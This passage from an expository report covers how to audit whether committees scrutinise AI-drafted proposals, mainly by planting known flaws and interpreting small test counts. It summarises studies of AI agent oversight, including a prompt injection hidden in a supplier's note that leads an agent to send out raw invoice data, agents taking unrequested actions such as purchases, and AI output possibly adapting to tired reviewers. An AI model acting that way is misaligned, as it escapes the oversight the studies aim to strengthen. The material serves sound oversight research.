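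Meetings now leave more records than they used to. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Digital Boardroom Governance*, a guidance note of November 2026, notes that one virtual meeting can produce recordings, transcripts, chat histories, AI-generated summaries and several versions of the board papers. It asks which record is authoritative if the recording, the transcript and the approved minutes differ. An auditor should settle that before counting anything, or the number of questions will depend on which file they read.

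### Questions and conditions

For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained a year of uncensored minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 items by hand, of which 1,037 were decisions and 1,422 were updates that required no decision (the paper's introduction swaps the two figures). She recorded whether directors asked for more information, whether they reshaped the proposal, and whether they voted as the chief executive wanted.

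Boards asked for further information on 8% of items and took the initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these or departed from the chief executive's proposal in a vote. A meeting covered about six items on average, so a board could be active in most of its meetings and still let most items through without a recorded request. Management gave the board more than one option in only about 1% of decisions, so directors who wanted an alternative usually had to ask for it or devise one.

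A specific question shows that someone engaged with the proposal, but silence is only weak evidence that nobody did. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, for example, could not see conversations outside the boardroom unless the minutes mentioned them. It is also easy to fake engagement by asking a generic question, such as whether the author has considered the risks.

An auditor can test for such generic questions by removing names and other obvious clues from them, then asking an outsider to match each question to one of ten proposals. If the outsider does little better than the one in ten expected from guessing, the questions could have been asked about any of the proposals. A good result is weaker evidence of scrutiny than it once was, because a chatbot given the proposal can write specific questions in seconds. The auditor could then ask the member which answer would have changed their vote.

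Conditions are stronger evidence than questions because they change what will happen. The resolution or the amended text records them, and they show that the body did not pass the draft exactly as it arrived. In the Israeli study, a board might revise a few details of a lease before approving it, or discuss a problem at length and adopt a new policy. If the Kingsland council had changed the $25 annual fee to a one-time charge, that would have been good evidence that someone had compared the draft with how the water department works.

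But a committee can attach "subject to review in 12 months" to everything it passes. An official can also include an excessive request for the committee to strike out, leaving the rest untouched. An auditor should count only conditions that respond to a specific part of the proposal, and should check whether the same wording appears elsewhere.

### Dissent

Open dissent was even rarer in the Israeli companies. Boards voted against the chief executive's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and only partly in line with it in another 1.5%, or about 2.5% in total. The rate was 1% on business matters and 4.5% on personnel and benefits. The working paper's abstract put disagreement with the chief executive at 3.3%, but that figure is the share of votes that were not unanimous. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach gave the rate as 2.5% in the published version of 2013.

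A dissenting vote shows that at least one member was willing to refuse, but not that the member found a flaw. People also dissent over politics or out of habit, and a member who wants to look independent can safely oppose a proposal that will pass anyway. The auditor therefore needs to know the member's reasons as well as the vote.

A lack of dissent is equally ambiguous, as two of the Israeli boards illustrate. Each thought that the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. The first demanded a new budget with large cuts, which Schwartz-Ziv coded as disagreement. In the second company, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his budget. An auditor who had only the votes would see that one board resisted and the other agreed, but would need the minutes to learn that both had examined the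 budget and objected to its size.

The second board still failed to scrutinise the budget in the sense that matters here, because its examination did not change the decision. An official who submits a chatbot's draft can also threaten to resign, as this chief executive did. These boards resemble a committee judging AI proposals more closely than Utah's judges do, though their directors could question the people who had written the plans.

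### How recording changes the discussion

Collecting review times, questions and minutes as evidence can change them. In 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them after five years. This let researchers compare what members said when they did not expect publication with what they said once they did.

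Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used language-processing software to make that comparison. In theory, publication could lead members to prepare better because outsiders would judge them (discipline), or to avoid saying anything that could make them look foolish (conformity). To separate the effect of publication from other changes over time, the researchers drew on the theory of career concerns, in which people who still have a reputation to build have the most reason to care about being watched. They subtracted the change among members with less at stake from the change among those with more.

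Hansen and colleagues found large changes in how central bankers spoke once they learned that their discussions would be made public. There was evidence of both discipline and conformity, with discipline apparently the stronger effect. The headline of the researchers' 2015 article described the debate as better informed, "though sterile". If a committee asks more questions after an auditor starts counting them, members may be better prepared, or they may be performing for the auditor. The auditor can reduce this problem by including meetings held before the count was announced. The effect may be smaller in a city council that already meets in public than it was among central bankers who had thought they were speaking privately.

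### Judgements written down first

The strongest evidence is a judgement that a member recorded before seeing the AI system's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it because it prevents the system's answer from anchoring the reviewer's and leaves a record to audit. Committees can also use private judgements to study how members influence each other, but here each member's judgement is compared with the AI system's draft.

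If a proposal has a single answer, such as a grant score, the member writes it down. For an ordinance, which has no single answer, the member would list what a sound version must contain. Before seeing the Kingsland draft, a council member might have written that data centers should go only in named existing districts, that the city must hold a public hearing, and that any fee should match the department's practice. The chair collects and timestamps the lists before circulating the draft.

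The auditor then counts the conflicts between the lists and the draft, and checks what happened to each one. If the draft fails three requirements and the minutes show that members raised two of them, they followed up two-thirds of the conflicts. This fraction leaves out flaws that nobody anticipated, so it is not a catch rate. But the check does show that members did not take all their standards from the draft, and it identifies where they gave way. Members are sometimes right to give way, since the draft may contain a good reason they had not thought of, so the minutes should record why they did.

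Members can make the exercise useless by writing requirements so vague that any draft would meet them, such as "the policy should be fair". They can also ask a chatbot for the list. If the same chatbot wrote the draft, the list and the draft may well share omissions, and their agreement will mean very little.

### What auditors and bank supervisors look for

Financial auditors have long had to judge whether a manager reviewed something or only signed it. They call such a review a management review control, and it is typically something like a finance director comparing each month's spending with the budget and investigating unusual differences. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, warned in a 2013 practice alert that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that the review works. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer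 examined, what they expected to see, how large a difference would have made them investigate, and what they did when they found one.

Suppose an AI system drafts a department's budget and puts staff costs at $4.35 million. The reviewer has already estimated $4 million by multiplying the number of staff by average pay, and has set a threshold of 5%, or $200,000. The draft is $350,000 above the estimate, so the reviewer must investigate. If the file contains a signature but no explanation of the difference, the control has failed, even if the higher figure turns out to be right.

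The auditor also asks whether the review is precise enough to catch an error that matters. This review would miss a mistake of $150,000. It would also miss two larger mistakes that cancel out if the reviewer looks only at the total. The reviewer's own figures need checking too, because an expectation based on a staff list that the same AI system compiled is not independent.

The method transfers well to budgets and forecasts, where a committee can calculate an expected figure in advance. It is harder to apply to an ordinance, but a list of requirements can partly replace the expected figure, and the committee can inquire into any requirement the ordinance doesn't meet.

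Bank supervisors add a test of whether the reviewer can change the outcome. In 2011 guidance on financial models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A bank has to check the current text because supervisors revise their guidance, but a committee can borrow the idea without being bound by it.

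By that standard, the Israeli board that gave way over the budget was competent enough to see the problem but did not use its influence. An auditor would want a record of objections and of what changed as a result. If reviewers raised 30 objections in a year and no proposal changed, either the objections were poor or nobody had to act on them.

### Signs of fading attention

Attention can also fade as a committee gets used to an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking several signs of this. A time signature appears when reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or when more complex work does not take longer to review. An override signature appears when reviewers disagree with the AI system less often, over time or as its work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. The paper argues for these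 measures but does not test them, and it is about people supervising AI agents rather than committees.

Here is how the signs might look in an invented committee that reviews 40 AI-generated proposals each quarter:

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 10,000 words | 14,000 words |
| Median review time per member | 45 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Length divided by time | 222 words a minute | 700 words a minute |
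| Proposals on which members requested evidence | 12 | 3 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |

In Utah, denials took longer than approvals, so a committee that began to approve more proposals would become faster on average even if its members read as carefully as before. That cannot explain the faster reviews here, because the approval rate held steady. The proposals also became longer, and a typical member in the fourth quarter spent too little time on them to read the whole text.

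These signs can still have innocent explanations. Members may have learned which sections matter, or staff may have started checking the drafts before the meeting. A falling override rate is as ambiguous as a rising approval rate. Such signs are a reason to investigate, most directly by planting flaws in proposals.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing signs of reviewer fatigue with the style of the AI system's output. If drafts become more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire, the system may be adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it. Mitchell and colleagues worry about systems trained with user approval as a sign of success, because a tired reviewer's quick approval then counts in the draft's favour. A committee could look for a change in style by comparing the length, summaries and expressions of doubt in drafts from different months, although a software update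 could also cause such a change.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. A member whose reappointment depends on review time has an incentive to leave the file open without reading it. Publishing figures only for the committee as a whole would weaken that incentive, but it would also hide the two members in seven who never opened the policy.

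## Planting known flaws in proposals

An auditor most needs to know whether a particular proposal was flawed, and votes, viewing logs and minutes don't record this. A tester can get around the problem by putting a known error into an otherwise ordinary proposal and recording what the committee does. If the committee approves the altered proposal, its scrutiny failed at least once, and the tester can conclude this without estimating how many flawed proposals the committee usually receives.

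In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, recommend this method for companies that develop AI. AI agents now do much of the research at these companies, while people still decide whether to train or release a new model. The paper suggests that each company report what share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents its staff override. A low share could mean that the staff are rubber-stamping proposals. They add that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who back up these companies' automated monitors, so the evidence for the method comes mostly from studies of journal reviewers and software users.

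### How to run a test

The tester begins by choosing flaws that should change the decision. Four types suit most committee papers: a false figure, an invented source, an omitted risk, and a conclusion that the data do not support. A member can find a false figure by comparing the text with an appendix, and an invented source by looking it up. An omitted risk is harder to find because the member has to know what should be there. Planting only false figures mostly tests whether the committee checks figures.

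Errors that staff or residents have found in earlier AI drafts are good models for planted flaws. A flaw invented by a person may look out of place in a chatbot's prose, so members could spot it more easily than the chatbot's own mistakes. The ratio Ghanem proposed for software would measure this difference.

Next, two or three experts read the altered paper. They should get exactly the documents that members will get and not know what the flaw is. If they can't find it in a reasonable time, a committee that misses it has not done badly. They also need to agree that a careful body would refuse the proposal as it stands.

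The tester then mixes the altered papers with at least as many unaltered ones, the controls needed to measure the false-rejection rate. The experts should read the controls too, because a chatbot may have left a flaw in one of them, and a committee would be right to send that paper back.

It is best to plant one flaw per paper. A member who finds one fatal error may reasonably stop reading, and the tester would then count the remaining errors as misses.

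The tester records which members named the flaw, whether anyone raised it at the meeting, and what the committee decided. The tester has to define before the test what counts as naming the flaw. For example, "Are we sure about the costs?" would not count, but "the cost leaves out installation" would. If possible, the scorer should not know which papers the tester altered.

Finally, the tester tells the committee about the flaw and replaces the altered paper with a correct one before any decision takes effect. The committee's clerk can keep a sealed list of altered papers and hold back approval of any paper on the list until the committee has voted again. City council papers are often public, so a planted error could mislead residents and reporters. A council might do better to test an internal panel that sees drafts before publication. Deceiving the committee also raises questions of consent,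 especially when the tester submits a whole proposal that deserves rejection.

### A worked example

Suppose a city's seven-member infrastructure committee receives an AI-drafted proposal to replace 5,000 street lamps. The city spends $600,000 a year on electricity for the old lamps, and the new ones would use 55% less, saving $330,000 a year. The supplier charges $198 a lamp including fitting, for a total of $990,000, so the project would pay for itself in three years. The city rejects energy projects that take longer than four years to pay back, so this one qualifies.

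The tester changes one line of the supplier's quote in the appendix, so that fitting now costs an extra $132 a lamp. That adds $660,000, which the draft leaves out. The true cost is now $1.65 million and the payback time is five years. The scoring sheet might look like this after the meeting:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the flaw? | The cost leaves out fitting: $990,000 instead of $1.65 million |
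| Where can members find it? | Line 4 of the supplier's quote |
| Why does it matter? | Payback takes five years, and the city's limit is four |
| Did the experts find it? | All three did, within 40 minutes |
| Who noted it before the meeting? | Two of the seven members |
| Did anyone raise it at the meeting? | One member did |
| What did the committee decide? | It approved the project, with a review after a year |
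| Result | Caught but not stopped |

The chair replied that the department would sort out the fitting costs later, and the committee moved on. To a tester who looked only at members' notes, this would have seemed a success.

The same test included seven other papers:

| Paper | Planted flaw | Did anyone name it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street lamps | False figure | Yes | Approved |
| Library hours | Invented source | No | Approved |
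| Flood barrier | Omitted risk | Yes | Sent back |
| Youth training | Conclusion the data do not support | No | Sent back as too long |
| Four unaltered papers | None | – | Three approved, one sent back |

The catch rate and the stop rate are both two in four, but only the flood barrier counts towards both. The false-rejection rate is one in four, which makes Youden's index 25 points. Eight papers are far too few for a firm estimate of any of these rates, but the street lamp vote shows a weakness the committee could fix at once by requiring papers with unresolved costs to go back to the department.

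### Errors planted in journal articles

Medical journals were testing their reviewers this way in the 1990s. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment with ten major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who sent back a review, 199 recommended a decision:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found |
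|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% |
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% |

On average, these reviewers found about 34% of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Yet 184 of the 199 (92%) would have rejected the article or sent it back for revision. A board or committee can therefore stop a very bad proposal while missing most of its flaws. However, the 92% is less impressive than it looks, because journals ask for revisions to most articles, including sound ones.

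In the same year Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers at another medical journal do better when they don't know the authors' names or have to sign their reports. They added eight weaknesses to an article the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The reviewers commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither condition made a significant difference to how many they found, but reviewers who did not know the names were less likely to recommend rejection. If committees behave similarly, hiding that an AI system wrote a proposal could change votes without helping anyone find its flaws.

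The largest of these trials, reported by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, involved 607 reviewers for the BMJ. The researchers sent each reviewer the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

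The flaw reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding it may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or reviewers who already disliked the paper may have looked harder for flaws.

Schroter and colleagues had also randomly assigned reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to ReimagineReview, a catalogue of peer review projects. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All the test papers were flawed, so the trial could not show whether training would also make reviewers reject sound papers more often.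 A Cochrane review of ten studies found that reviewer training may slightly improve error detection. A one-day course would therefore probably not fix the problem for a committee that scores badly.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a review and untrained reviewers spent 109. They still missed about two-thirds of the major errors, which is another reason not to treat review time as evidence of scrutiny.

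The trials with journal reviewers make it unsafe to assume that an expert who reads a document carefully will notice most of its serious errors, though they do not provide a catch rate that a city council could adopt as its own. Journal reviewers know their field better than most committee members know theirs, but they work alone and only advise an editor. The papers also had human authors, and the trials are all more than 20 years old.

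### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

The largest recent experiment tested people who approve an AI agent's actions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which could be because the commands are harmless or because the users are careless. To find out which, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

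The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which can block an action without asking the user, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
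|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If testers had reviewed only what the check let through, they would have stopped six of 116, or 5%. That is well below their overall rate, although six is a small number. It suggests that some commands are hard for both people and software, so a human reviewer may add less to an automated one than their separate scores imply.

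Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Their attention may have faded, or those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they stopped harmful ones about 11 percentage points more often overall and about two points more often late in a session, which is close to approving at random.

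The experiment has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic was testing its own product. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, the kind the check is meant to block.

The check scored lower at first on harder cases. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the check. Apollo retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Someone testing a committee should likewise save some flaws for the second round, because otherwise that round will mostly measure whether members remember the first.

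Evidence from real work supports the result of the main experiment. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

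We can't infer from these results how a committee would treat a 40-page policy, which members can read in advance and discuss. The experiment is more relevant to the routine items that councils pass in bulk.

### Rules set in advance

A committee might hope to avoid this fatigue by deciding in advance what it will never accept. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* by asking 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, while the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

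One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and let 94.1% of the necessary ones go ahead. The second blocked 53.9% and let 96.9% go ahead. The group with rules blocked 39.6% of the excessive actions (97 of 245). After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 points lower than the first group's and 14.5 points lower than the second's, but the 14.5-point gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The group with rules also let most necessary actions go ahead, and in the sample Yan recruited before topping up this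 group, the share was 3.8 points higher than in the first group. People with rules may therefore have been more permissive in general, rather than worse at telling the two kinds of action apart.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw, including 24 of the 56 that matched an example to which they had answered "never" before the task began. Writing down requirements before reading a draft, as the previous section recommended, may therefore achieve little unless somebody later checks the draft against them.

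Yan's results also show how much the stop rate depends on the choice of flaws. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The phone call was outside the assigned task, but many people would consider it helpful. Leaving out the call raises that group's stop rate from about 60% to 68%. A tester should agree with the experts beforehand on what counts as a flaw, because dropping a disputed item afterwards makes it easy to choose the score.

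The participants were online volunteers who earned $10 for about 11 minutes of work, and they risked no money or data of their own. A committee that writes standing rules has more at stake and more time to make those rules specific. But committees also often say "bring it back to us", which only postpones the decision.

### Showing the consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better description of each request would help. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by tracing where the file's contents came from.

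Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six harmful and six legitimate. Twenty people used each of four displays:

| Display | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 37 points | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 47 points | 23 seconds |
| Original instruction and log of earlier steps added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55 points | 39 seconds |
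| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 62 points | 33 seconds |

Between the first display and the last, approvals of harmful requests fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, while approvals of legitimate ones fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts seemed to help a little more, but that could be chance, because the estimated effect on harmful approvals, after adjustment, ranged from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about four.

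A committee could try something similar by putting the instruction the official gave the chatbot and a plain statement of what would change on the front page of each proposal. In Kingsland the statement might have read, "Large data centers may be built in light industrial and heavy industrial districts. The city has no heavy industrial district." Somebody would have had to check the zoning code to write the second sentence, and that check might have been more useful than the display.

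A summary can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may come to rely on summaries, and they propose testing people with deliberately false or incomplete ones. A front-page summary written by a chatbot is therefore a good place to plant a flaw. The volunteers in their study spent less than a minute on a typical decision, so the exact percentages have little bearing on a committee that meets for two hours.

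### Permanent tests in airports and laboratories

These experiments each measured people once, but some workplaces test people continually. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inserts images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them. Screeners don't know which bags will contain a false image. Because no weapon is actually present, the tests can run during ordinary work without endangering passengers.

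Clinical laboratories in the US must regularly analyse samples whose correct results only an outside body knows. Laboratories that fail to take part face sanctions, as Pistillo and colleagues note. For most tests, federal rules require five samples three times a year. The staff who normally test patients' samples must run these samples in the same way and the same number of times, and the laboratory may not send them elsewhere. These handling rules are necessary because staff can usually tell these samples from patients' samples.

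A committee could give members a paper as an exercise and tell them it contains a flaw, which measures whether they can find the flaw when they are trying to. It could also plant similar flaws in ordinary meeting packets. If members find 70% of the flaws in the exercise but only 20% in meetings, they have the knowledge but lack the time or attention. If they find 25% in the exercise and 20% in meetings, expert help would improve their scrutiny more than a shorter agenda would.

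The airport tests show how incomplete records can weaken such a programme. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the office that audits the US government for Congress, examined the image projection results for fiscal years 2009 to 2014. HSToday reported that the results airports sent to the national database were incomplete in every one of those years. The causes were incompatible software and the lack of an automatic way to upload the data. The gaps limited TSA's ability to use the results in training. GAO has since marked its recommendation to collect complete results as implemented.

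TSA also sends undercover testers through checkpoints with guns and simulated bombs. GAO auditors watched 26 of these tests for a 2019 report. Two TSA offices ran the tests, and according to Defense Daily, GAO found that only one could ensure the quality of its results. Inspectors had referred nine security weaknesses for correction since 2015, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them through the process it had set up.

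GAO noted in 2008 that equipment or procedures, as well as screeners, could cause failures in airport screening tests. Likewise, a committee may miss a planted flaw because the clerk left out an appendix or the chair allowed four minutes for the item. The scoring sheet should therefore record what members received and how long they had.

### Rare flaws are easier to miss

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people are worse at finding things they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

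The same thing could happen when members read a policy, even though that is not a visual search. Suppose an odd-looking figure appears in 60% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones. If half of all proposals are flawed, a proposal with an odd figure has an 86% chance of being flawed (0.30 ÷ 0.35). If only 5% are flawed, the chance is 24% (0.03 ÷ 0.125). A member who objects when a flaw seems more likely than not would notice the figure in both cases but object only in the first.

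Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, and the researchers caution that professional reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were excessive. If one in 20 of the proposals a committee receives is seriously flawed, a test in which half are flawed will probably overstate how well the committee does in an ordinary month.

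The tester can make planted flaws as rare as native ones, but then a committee that sees 100 proposals a year gets about five tests. Another option is to make the programme permanent. If five of the 100 proposals already have serious flaws and the tester adds flaws to five sound ones, the share doubles to 10%. This gives members more reason to keep looking, so the programme improves their scrutiny as well as measuring it. But the score describes a committee under test, and scrutiny may fall if the tests stop.

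### When reviewers suspect a test

People may also take more care when they think somebody is testing them. Pistillo and colleagues cite GAO's 2019 report on airport tests as support, and conclude that planted flaws plausibly overstate how much reviewers detect in practice. Godlee and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons, because one of their five groups received the altered article in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study. That group did not perform significantly differently from the others, but with 221 replies spread over five groups, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

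Let s be the share of planted flaws that members suspect are tests. Let c₁ be the stop rate when they suspect a test and c₀ the rate when they do not. The measured stop rate is then

s·c₁ + (1 − s)·c₀.

If members suspect half of the tests, and stop 60% of those and 20% of the rest, the measured rate is 40%, twice the committee's rate when it suspects nothing. After disclosure, the tester can estimate the share of tests suspected by asking members which papers they had suspected. The answers should be treated with some caution, because a member may suspect a paper only after finding a strange error in it, in which case the suspicion didn't help them catch the flaw.

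As long as suspicion makes members more careful, c₀, the rate at which they catch flaws when they are not on guard, cannot be higher than the measured rate. A committee that stops 15% of planted flaws while on guard will stop at most about 15% when it is not. The tests are therefore worth running even when members know about them, because a low score still indicates weak scrutiny, although a high one may be inflated. A committee can also announce the programme in advance and keep only the dates and the papers secret.

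That argument assumes the test does not make people less careful, and some tests might. Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study, which could have made them more alert, but they were also working on someone else's code. They might have stopped more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands if they had been protecting their own projects. Planting flaws in real papers for ordinary meetings avoids this problem, because members have good reason to believe their votes will count.

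## How much a small number of tests can prove

If a committee decides on 40 proposals a year, a tester can plant flaws in only a few of them before tests take up too much of the agenda. At four tests a year, 12 tests take three years, 30 take seven and a half, and 200 take fifty. Most boards will therefore have only a handful of results, which can prove less than people tend to assume.

### After a perfect score

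Suppose a committee catches all four of the flaws a tester planted. Its miss rate, the share of flaws it fails to catch, was zero in the test, but a fairly careless committee can also catch four in a row by luck. If the true miss rate is p and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of a perfect score in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

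p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After four tests without a miss, the limit is 53%. A committee that misses about half of all flaws would still get a perfect score on four tests about one time in 20. The limit falls to 22% after 12 tests without a miss and 10% after 30. For 30 or more tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

A few tests can show that a committee is weak more easily than they can show that it is good. A committee that catches 90% of flaws would miss two or more out of four only about 5% of the time. The infrastructure committee in the street lamp example missed two of four, which is fair evidence that its catch rate is below 90%. Four tests are too few to show how far below, since the 95% interval for that rate runs from 7% to 93%. The committee also sent back one of the four unaltered papers, and the 95% interval for its false-rejection rate runs from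 1% to 81%.

By comparison, testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval from about 11.6% to 15.8%. The interval is narrow because so many people took part, each judging one dangerous command. It accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if the commands had not closely resembled the ones users really face.

### Telling a good committee from a mediocre one

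An organisation may care less about the exact catch rate than about whether its committee is good or mediocre. Suppose "good" means catching 90% of planted flaws and "mediocre" means catching 60%. The tester sets a pass mark in advance and can make two mistakes, passing a mediocre committee or failing a good one:

| Tests | Misses allowed | Chance that a 60% committee passes | Chance that a 90% committee fails |
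|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 13% | 34% |
| 12 | 2 | 8% | 11% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 4% |
| 30 | 6 | 2% | 3% |

With four tests, a pass mark of four out of four would fail a third of the good committees. Allowing one miss would fail fewer of them but pass nearly half of the mediocre ones. It takes about 20 tests to bring both the risk of failing a good committee and the risk of passing a mediocre one down to around 5%.

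Comparing two committees, or one committee before and after a reform, takes more tests than scoring a single committee because chance affects both scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 32 tests on each side. Detecting a difference between 90% and 80% takes about 200 on each side. If a board changes its procedures and its score rises from seven out of ten to nine out of ten, it has very little evidence about whether the change worked.

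### Pooling results

Combining results from several committees or years gives a larger number of tests. Ten councils that each run 12 tests have 120 between them. If none of the ten misses a flaw, the 95% upper limit on their average miss rate is 2.5%, compared with 22% for each council alone.

The lower figure applies only to the average. Suppose nine of the councils never miss a flaw and the tenth misses 20% of them. The tenth would still miss nothing in its 12 tests about 7% of the time, and the pooled result would then show no misses even though one council has a problem.

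Results from the same committee tend to resemble each other, so a tester learns less about committees in general from 12 tests of one committee than from one test each of 12 committees. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of tests per committee and r measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the results within a committee are. If 10 committees are tested 12 times each and r is 0.1, the 120 tests are worth about 57 independent ones. For the same reason, seven members who read the same altered paper count as one test of the committee.

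Pooling test results over time assumes that the catch rate stays the same. In Anthropic's experiment it fell as sessions went on, so the overall figure of 13.6% is too low for an alert tester and too high for a tired one. A committee that pools seven years of results would be combining results from different members, who reviewed drafts from several generations of chatbot.

The detection rate also depends heavily on the mix of flaws. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people searched a spreadsheet for 15 planted errors. They found 37% on average, but the rate was 58% for a formula that left out a variable and 2% for a fault in how the spreadsheet handled the year 2000. A tester could change the average a lot by planting more of one kind and fewer of the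 other. Tests whose results will be pooled should therefore use the same mix of flaws for every committee and year, and the tester should report the results for each kind of flaw as well as the total.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many native flaws remain in a set of papers. Software engineers call the method error seeding, and Aurigemma and Panko trace it to work by Mills in 1972. One member of a team puts known errors into a program and another looks for errors of any kind. The share of planted errors that the second person finds is used to estimate the share of native errors found.

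Suppose a tester plants ten flaws in a batch of AI-drafted papers, one per paper. The committee finds six of them, along with nine flaws that the chatbot made on its own. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the nine are 60% of the native flaws:

native flaws = native flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found = 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15.

That leaves six native flaws hidden. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) calls this the labelled fishes problem, after the practice of marking some fish, returning them to the lake and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

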